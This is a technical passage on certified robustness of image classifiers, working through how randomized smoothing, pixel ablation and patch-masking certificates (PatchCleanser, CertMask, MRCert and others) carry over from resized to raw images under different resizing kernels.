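Suppose the top label comes up with probability at least p under Gaussian noise of strength σ, and all other labels share the remaining 1 − p. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then simplifies to

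r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, but it uses this type of guarantee and rates it the best-performing of the smoothing methods.

The theorem holds for "any deterministic or random function", so that function can be a resize followed by a network. If a system adds the noise to the raw image, resizes each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label, then r is a radius on the raw image for every kernel and scale factor, and calculating it does not involve the operator norm. Rounding the resized image to whole grey levels needs no allowance of 1.52, and a median filter before the resize does not halve the radius. These steps can still make the network wrong more often, which lowers p and therefore r.

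The guarantee applies only to a system that answers by voting over noisy copies. If a system certifies with noisy copies but takes its label from one clean run of the network, that label has no certificate. Voting takes time, but much less than certifying. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds to predict a label with 100. With 100 copies, the system was correct for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct for 69% and abstained on 1%. The certificate rules out a different label but not an abstention, which an attacker can cause by using a change slightly smaller than r to push p close to one half.

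### The same noise after resizing

The alternative, used in most published work, is to resize the image once and add the noise to the result. When noise ε is added to the raw image x instead, the network receives Rx + Rε, because resizing is linear. Rε is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²RRᵀ. The diagonal of this matrix gives the variance of the noise in each resized value, and the other entries give the covariance between the noise in different values.

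For a box filter with a whole-number scale factor s, RRᵀ = I/s², so the network receives independent noise of strength σ/s. For nearest-neighbour resizing, RRᵀ = I, so the strength stays σ. A network that tolerates noise of strength 0.25 can therefore handle raw noise of strength 0.25s with a box filter, but only 0.25 with nearest-neighbour resizing.

Take an 896 × 896 image resized to 224 × 224, so that s = 4, and suppose the network returns the top label with probability 0.9 when its input carries noise of 0.25. The radius on the resized image is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The table shows how much raw noise produces the same noise at the network, and the raw radius that follows:

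| Kernel at s = 4 | RRᵀ | Raw noise σ | Raw ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | I | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Fixed-width bicubic (a = −0.75) | 0.52 · I | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Plain bilinear | I/4 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Box | I/16 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Dividing 0.32 by each kernel's operator norm gives the same last column. For these four kernels, adding the noise before or after resizing gives the same radius, because the network receives the same noise either way.

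The equality assumes that the software resizes the noisy raw image in floating point. Noise of strength 1.00 is as large as the whole range from black to white, and if the resizing library accepts only 8-bit images, the system must first clip the noisy values to between 0 and 1. After clipping, a pixel with true value 0.2 averages 0.39, and one with true value 0.8 averages 0.61. The certificate remains valid, but the network receives an image with little more than a third of the original contrast, so p falls.

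### When output pixels share raw pixels

The rows of R overlap for the triangle filter and other wide kernels, so the network receives correlated noise. At s = 4, each output of the triangle filter is a weighted average of eight raw pixels per axis, with weights of 1/32, 3/32, 5/32, 7/32, 7/32, 5/32, 3/32 and 1/32. Neighbouring outputs share four of these pixels. With raw noise of 1.00, each resized value has noise of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the box filter, and the noise in adjacent values has a correlation of 0.26.

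The strength of the noise also depends on the pattern. It is 0.25 along a uniform brightness shift, as with the box filter, but only 0.08 along a checkerboard, because this filter averages away most of the fine noise.

Adding noise before resizing can always match the radius obtained by adding noise after resizing and dividing by the operator norm. Suppose independent noise of strength τ on the resized image gives a radius of τ · Φ⁻¹(p) there. The system could instead add noise of strength σ = τ/‖R‖₂ to the original image. After resizing, this noise has strength at most τ along every pattern, and the system can add extra noise to bring every pattern up to exactly τ. The network then receives the same noise as before and returns the same p. Since the theorem allows random functions, the extra noise counts as part of the classifier, and the radius on the original image is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = τ · Φ⁻¹(p)/‖R‖₂.

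Leaving out the extra noise gives the network a cleaner image, which usually raises p and therefore the radius, although a particular network could do worse. Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy when the training noise differed in strength from the noise used for certification, especially when the training noise was weaker. A network used this way should therefore be trained on images that had noise added before resizing.

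Plain bilinear resizing from 449 to 224 pixels could gain the most, because only the outputs near the centre come close to copying single pixels. Raw noise of 0.25 becomes noise of nearly 0.25 in those outputs and about 0.125 in the corners, with a root mean square of 0.167 over the whole picture. A system could therefore raise the raw noise to 0.375 before the root mean square reached 0.25. If the network kept the same p, the raw radius would be 1.5 times as large.

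Adding the smoothing noise before resizing does not remove the weakness that scaling attacks exploit. Every noisy copy passes through the same resize, so with nearest-neighbour resizing an attacker can still fill the pixels that are not sampled with a decoy picture.

Adding noise before resizing also takes more computation. An 896 × 896 colour image needs 2.4 million random numbers per noisy copy, compared with 150,528 at 224 × 224, and 100,000 copies need 100,000 resizes. If the resizing matrix R is known exactly, the image can instead be resized once and noise with covariance σ²RRᵀ added to the result. The network receives the same distribution of inputs, so the certificate is the same.

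### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

To illustrate their argument that larger images tolerate more noise, Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise only in the larger image, because a viewer can average neighbouring pixels. They prove for s = 2 that averaging 2 × 2 blocks turns any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images of twice the side length, with the same labels and twice the radius.

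*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. The experiment reduced the photographs first, added the noise, and then copied pixels to return every image to 32 × 32, so that the same network design could classify all three. A separate network trained for each size and noise level. The next table shows whether the median of 500 test images received a certificate for its correct label:

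| Image side | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | no | no | no |
| 16 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 32 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The strongest noise the median image tolerated doubled each time the side length doubled, as expected from the averaging argument. The test is coarse because the noise levels roughly double from one column to the next.

The paper found no such gain between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet inputs have seven times the side length. Cohen and colleagues report accuracies that fit this. When the noise rose from 0.25 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 44% on ImageNet, a loss of about a third or slightly more on each. If the additional ImageNet pixels had only repeated information, noise of 1.75 would have reduced accuracy on ImageNet no more than noise of 0.25 did on CIFAR-10. *Curse of Dimensionality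 on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* explains that people use high-resolution datasets for tasks they could not solve well at low resolution, so the network needs the fine detail that noise destroys. ImageNet also has 1,000 labels, against 10 for CIFAR-10.

Shrinking a photograph before classifying it is the favourable case in this disagreement. A 224 × 224 network doesn't need the extra pixels of an 896 × 896 photograph, and averaging them with a box filter makes the certified radius on the original four times the radius on the downscaled image. A network that reads all 896 × 896 pixels may depend on detail that noise four times as strong would destroy. Its designers could average the pixels too, but they would lose the detail for which they chose the larger input.

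### The ℓ∞ radius as images grow

The theorem of Blum and colleagues implies that, at a fixed noise strength, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. They checked this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 and raising the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar, so raising the noise with the side length kept the radius about the same on images that contained no new detail.

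Their best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of two grey levels. Guaranteeing that ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 3.04 for a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 12% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0. The comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of resolution on certified accuracy, because the two groups trained their networks differently and the tasks differ in difficulty.

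When a system shrinks an image with a box filter or nearest-neighbour resizing, the ℓ∞ radius stays at r/√n however large the raw image is, so raw resolution above the network's input size causes no further loss. This is consistent with the theorem because the raw noise can grow with the side length when the system uses a box filter, and the classifier ignores some raw values when it uses nearest-neighbour resizing.

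Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of values before smoothing, but leave this to future work. Averaging is one way to do it. At 56 × 56 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of only 0.76 covers changes of up to two grey levels in every value. But a 224 × 224 classifier that first averaged its input down to 56 × 56 would turn that radius into 3.04, which is the radius it needs to cover the same changes at its own size. Shrinking the image further therefore helps only if the larger network does not make use of the redundancy between neighbouring pixels.

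### Dual randomized smoothing

The method of Xia and colleagues, which smooths a classifier on each half of an image, forms the halves from 2 × 2 blocks. If a block contains

```
a  b
c  d
```

one half receives a and d, and the other receives b and c. For a 224 × 224 image, each half has 25,088 of the 50,176 pixels. The method adds noise to each half and then enlarges the noisy halves to the original size by interpolation, so that networks trained on whole images need only further training. Let p₁ and p₂ be lower bounds on the probability of the top label in each half. If they add up to at least 1, the certified radius is

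r = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

and otherwise the method abstains. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8, the radius is 0.177 × (1.28 + 0.84) ≈ 0.375.

Nearest-neighbour resizing at s = 2 would keep only one pixel per block, for example a, whereas the two halves together use all four. A change confined to one half can exceed the stated radius and still be harmless, because it has to outweigh the votes of both halves while altering only one. If each half has a radius of 0.5, the combined radius is 0.71, but a change that touches only a and d in every block is harmless up to 1.0.

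If an attacker replaced a and d throughout a sheep photograph with pixels from a wolf photograph, one network would classify the image as a wolf and the other as a sheep. The two sums would be nearly equal, and the method would abstain or certify a tiny radius.

When both halves are equally certain, the combined radius is √2 times the radius of either half. Dual smoothing therefore raises the limit on the certified radius from about 5σ to about 7σ at every image size. Xia and colleagues present it as a remedy for a limit that falls as 1/√d, but the limit is also proportional to the total length of the noise, which grows as σ√d, so the two effects cancel when σ is fixed. Their plot shows a decline because it sets σ = 1/√d.

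Averaging with an area-weighted box filter that shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 158 × 158 also makes the radius about √2 times as large, because the filter's norm is about 0.71. The smaller image has about as many pixels as one half. Averaging needs one network instead of two, but it discards fine detail, whereas the two halves together preserve every pixel.

The combined radius applies to the image that the method splits. If a system shrinks a photograph to 224 × 224 before splitting it, some raw pixels may still have no effect on the resized image, and the radius needs the usual conversion.

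### Certified accuracies

Xia and colleagues compared their method with ordinary smoothing under three kinds of training. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalises a network for changing its answer between noisy copies. Diffusion denoising uses an image generator to remove the noise before classification. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the better of two noise pairs for dual smoothing:

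| Training | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ordinary | 67.0 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Gaussian | dual | 70.6 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Consistency | ordinary | 64.8 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 0 |
| Consistency | dual | 69.2 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.0 |
| Denoising | ordinary | 66.8 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Denoising | dual | 68.2 | 53.4 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 24.4 |

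The zeros in the last column come from the choice of noise. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. The comparison used ordinary smoothing with σ up to 0.5, so its radius could not exceed 1.9. With σ = 1.00, Cohen and colleagues reached 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, so under Gaussian training the dual method gains about two percentage points there rather than 21.

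The gains at smaller radii are modest for the first two kinds of training. The dual method could also choose from four noise levels instead of two, and it runs the network on 100,000 copies of each half. At σ = 0.25 under Gaussian training, the average certified radius rose from 0.48 to 0.62, a 29% increase compared with a theoretical 41%. Each network receives only half of the pixels, which makes it somewhat less certain.

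The figures in the two denoising rows are not proven radii. The proof requires each classifier to depend only on its own half. For these rows, Xia and colleagues put the noisy halves back together before denoising, so a change to one half can affect the classifier for the other. They argue that a change designed to fool the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, but this is an assumption about attacks.

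*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0 for the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function, works out how the noise affects that function's output, and derives the label probabilities from the result. The paper also reports better accuracy on ImageNet and certification nearly ten times as fast.

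The comparison with sampled certificates is fair only if the calculation never overstates p. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, a true p of 0.9 gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, but overstating it as 0.99 gives 1.16. Sampling has a known chance of such an error, whereas the error of a linear approximation depends on how nonlinear the network is near the image.

Even with a box filter, adding the noise after the resize and converting the radius gives an ℓ1 guarantee about s times as large as adding the noise to the original. The box filter multiplies ℓ1 radii by s², so at s = 4, a radius of 3.0 on a 32 × 32 image becomes 48 on a 128 × 128 original. If the system instead adds uniform or Laplace noise to the original, averaging 16 values cuts the noise's strength by only a factor of 4, so the system can use noise four times as strong. The ℓ1 radius grows in proportion to the noise, to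 about 12, if p is unchanged. This is plausible because *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* found that p depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

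## Certificates against changed pixels and patches

Some certificates limit how many pixels an attacker can change, or the size of the square that contains them (as with a sticker on a road sign), rather than the norm of the change. The attacker can give those pixels any values. Converting these certificates to the raw image requires counting pixels instead of computing operator norms, because the result depends only on which raw pixels are used to compute each downscaled pixel. Rounding, clipping and negative weights therefore require no correction.

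### Scattered pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapted randomized smoothing to pixel counts. Instead of adding noise, their method keeps a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy and hides the rest. A changed pixel can influence a copy only if the copy keeps it. If each copy keeps e of the d pixels, the probability that it contains at least one of k changed pixels is

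Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The changes can lower the top label's probability p by at most Δ, so the label is safe if p − Δ is above 1/2. For a 224 × 224 image with e = 1,000 and k = 16, Δ is about 0.28, and the label needs a probability above 0.78. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes later methods, including deterministic ones. Its own deterministic method gave better certificates than random ablation at most radii on MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small grey images.

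To convert such a certificate, we need the largest number of output pixels that one raw pixel can affect. Along one axis, output centres are s raw pixels apart, so a kernel w pixels wide reaches a given raw pixel from at most ⌈w/s⌉ centres, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Over two axes the number is the square of this. The last column converts the 16-pixel certificate:

| Kernel | Outputs affected by one raw pixel | Raw pixels covered by k | For k = 16 |
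|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, plain bilinear (s ≥ 2), box (whole-number s) | 1 | k | 16 |
| Antialiased triangle | 4 | k/4 | 4 |
| Antialiased bicubic | 16 | k/16 | 1 |
| Antialiased Lanczos | 36 | k/36 | 0 |

The result has to be rounded down, so under Lanczos the certificate does not cover even one raw pixel. The table leaves out the scale factor because it does not affect how many raw pixels are covered. For example, under nearest-neighbour resizing, a certificate for 16 resized pixels covers 16 raw pixels whether the raw image is 448 or 4,480 pixels wide.

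### Why the count is pessimistic

The wide antialiased kernels, which weaken scaling attacks, do worst in this table. The count includes every output pixel that changes, however slightly. With Lanczos resizing at s = 4, turning one raw pixel next to an output's centre from black to white moves the nearest output by about 15 grey levels, two others by 1.9 and two by 1.3. The remaining 31 of the 36 affected outputs move by less than half a level, and many of them would not change after rounding. The certificate still allows each of the 36 to take any value from black to white.

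An attacker who changes one raw pixel in every 4 × 4 block can change every output pixel with either the box filter or nearest-neighbour resizing. With the box filter, each output pixel changes by at most 1/16 of the full range, while with nearest-neighbour resizing it can take any value.

An ℓ2 certificate does account for this difference. With a box filter at s = 4, turning one raw pixel from black to white in all three channels moves the resized image by √3/16 ≈ 0.11. Changing several pixels moves it furthest when they share a block, and changing four in one block moves it by up to 0.43. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the unrounded resized image therefore covers arbitrary changes to any four raw pixels at s = 4 and any 18 at s = 8. With nearest-neighbour resizing it does not cover arbitrary changes to even one pixel, because a single pixel can move the resized image by 1.73. A system with both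 kinds of certificate can report whichever covers more raw pixels.

### Double masking

A patch attack changes one contiguous region, usually modelled as a square that the attacker can place anywhere. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) presents a defense that relies on the changes being confined to one patch rather than scattered. It classifies many small regions of the image separately and takes a majority vote. If the regions are vertical bands b pixels wide, one starting at each column, a patch p pixels wide touches at most p + b − 1 of them. The patch cannot change the winning label if that label leads by more than twice that number of votes. On CIFAR-10, the method certified about 57.6% of images against 5 × 5 patches, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about 83.8%.

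A network that sees only small regions loses accuracy on harder tasks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid this by hiding parts of the image from an ordinary network. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the default setup uses 36 square masks, six per axis. The paper's formulas put them 33 pixels apart and make them 64 pixels wide, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it lies. The defence then works as follows:

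1. Classify the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If all the resulting labels agree with that mask's label, return it.
3. If no label passes, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. There are 36 × 37/2 = 666 such pairs. If the network passes, the defence returns the correct label for every patch of the stated size. The proof rules out a wrong answer at each step:

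- The labels cannot all agree on a wrong label in step 1, because one mask hides the patch, and the network then sees the clean image under that mask.
- A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- The defence cannot reach step 3 with a wrong majority. The mask that hides the patch would then be in the minority, and all its second-round labels would be correct, so step 2 would already have returned the correct label.

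With a vision transformer, a common type of network, the defence certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the pixels. Its accuracy on unpatched images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch.

The condition is hard to meet when the decisive detail is small. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on German traffic signs, the same defence certified only 1.7% of images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another, because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training the networks on images with pairs of the defence's masks applied raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

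In the newer *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim a much higher figure on ImageNet, 75.5% for a 2% patch, using a single round of masks that hides every possible patch at least six times. Their proofs establish this coverage but do not show that the final vote recovers the correct label. The rule returns a label that appears exactly six times, and otherwise the majority label. If the classifier also gives the correct label under one mask that does not hide the attacker's patch, that label can appear seven times. If all the other masks give the same wrong label, the rule then returns the wrong one. Until a proof excludes this case, 62.1% is the safer figure to convert.

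### Certifying an image that already has a patch

PatchCleanser certifies the clean image, which a deployed system may never receive. The system could run the same test on each image it receives, using the network's own label in place of the true one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this test always fails on a patched version of a certified image if the patch changes the undefended network's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the network's label for the patched image, so the labels cannot all agree, as the test requires. The defence still returns the correct label but cannot certify it.

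MRCert checks up to four masks at a time and can certify patched images. In a test with real attacks using 16 × 16 patches on ImageNet, it certified 35.1% of the images whose label the patch had changed, while PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none. The additional masks reduce the share of clean images it can certify. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE and between 38% and 41% for defences based on voting over image regions.

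### Converting a patch

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, give a formula for the number of network features that a patch can corrupt. If each feature depends on r pixels along an axis and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch of side p corrupts at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features per axis. Resizing has the same structure, with output pixels in place of features, the kernel width w in place of r, and the scale factor as s. An output changes only if its window overlaps the patch. The window can start anywhere from w − 1 pixels before the patch to the patch's last pixel, which gives p + w − 1 positions, and only one position in s is the start of a window.

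The affected outputs form a block. A certificate for a 32 × 32 patch therefore covers the raw patch if p + w − 1 is at most 32s, so the largest safe side is

p = 32s − w + 1.

At s = 4, this is 129 − w:

| Kernel | Width w at s = 4 | Largest safe raw side | Share of the raw image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 128 | 2.04% |
| Plain bilinear | 2 | 127 | 2.01% |
| Box | 4 | 125 | 1.95% |
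| Antialiased triangle | 8 | 121 | 1.82% |
| Antialiased bicubic | 16 | 113 | 1.59% |
| Antialiased Lanczos | 24 | 105 | 1.37% |

A 32 × 32 patch covers 2.04% of the resized image, so even Lanczos resizing keeps about two thirds of the certified share. These figures hold for any patch position. A patch aligned with the grid can be larger, for example 128 × 128 under the box filter, but an attacker can shift that patch by one pixel so that it touches 33 blocks per axis instead of 32.

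One extra pixel can invalidate a patch certificate. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that PatchGuard, an earlier defence, gives no robustness against patches even slightly larger than the planned size. PatchCleanser also needs a correct upper limit on the patch size, but a small margin can be added without using more masks. For example, masks 64 pixels wide cover every 33 × 33 patch if they are placed 32 pixels apart instead of 33. To protect against a 128 × 128 patch on the original image under Lanczos resizing, the masks must cover every 38 × 38 patch on the resized image, which requires a mask width of 69 pixels. The certificate must be recomputed with the new masks.

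As with smoothing noise, the system can instead put the masks on the raw image and resize each masked copy. The proof of Xiang and colleagues works for any classifier, including one that resizes its input, so the patch size does not have to be converted to resized pixels. For a 128 × 128 patch on an 896 × 896 image, the masks are 256 pixels wide. Under Lanczos resizing, each mask alters up to 70 output pixels per axis, about the same as the 69-pixel masks used on the resized image. The system also has to resize every masked copy instead of resizing the image once.

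The patch formula depends only on the window of raw pixels used to compute each output pixel, so it also holds for nonlinear filters. The selective median filter, a defence against scaling attacks, uses windows 8 pixels wide at s = 4. It has a safe side of 121 when followed by nearest-neighbour resizing, the same as the triangle filter.

### Enlarged images

Enlarging an image, unlike downscaling it, spreads a patch over more pixels. Xiang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 with bicubic resizing and certified 89.1% of them against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. That share is 5 × 5 pixels on the original image or 35 × 35 on the enlarged one.

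These two patches are not equivalent, because bicubic resizing lets an original pixel affect outputs up to two original pixels away on each side. A 5 × 5 patch on the original therefore alters a block of up to 55 × 55 outputs. If the certificate is for 35 × 35 patches on the enlarged image, it covers only a 2 × 2 patch on the original, which alters 34 × 34 outputs. The 89.1% would then not be directly comparable with the 57.6% that region voting reached for 5 × 5 patches on the original images.

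### Contiguous and scattered changes

A 32 × 32 patch contains 1,024 pixels. The next table shows what a certificate for 1,024 resized pixels covers on the raw image at s = 4, depending on whether the pixels have to form a square:

| Kernel | Raw pixels in the largest safe square | Scattered raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Box | 15,625 | 1,024 |
| Antialiased triangle | 14,641 | 256 |
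| Antialiased bicubic | 12,769 | 64 |
| Antialiased Lanczos | 11,025 | 28 |

With the triangle filter, the safe square grows with the raw image, but the safe number of scattered pixels stays at 256. At even scale factors s, the square's side is 30s + 1 pixels, which is 241 at s = 8. Neighbouring raw pixels mostly affect the same outputs, so enlarging a patch affects few new ones, whereas scattered pixels can each affect outputs that no other changed pixel reaches.

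Masking can handle several separate patches, but certification quickly gets harder as patches are added. To certify an image against K patches, the network must predict the correct label under every combination of 2K masks. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet images against one patch covering 2% of the pixels, and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Sixteen scattered pixels count as sixteen tiny patches, so the network would have to recognise the picture under up to 32 masks at once.

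Under nearest-neighbour resizing, a scaling attack replaces the whole resized image by altering 1/s² of the raw pixels, or one in sixteen at s = 4. Altering the same number of pixels in a square patch changes only one sixteenth of the resized image.
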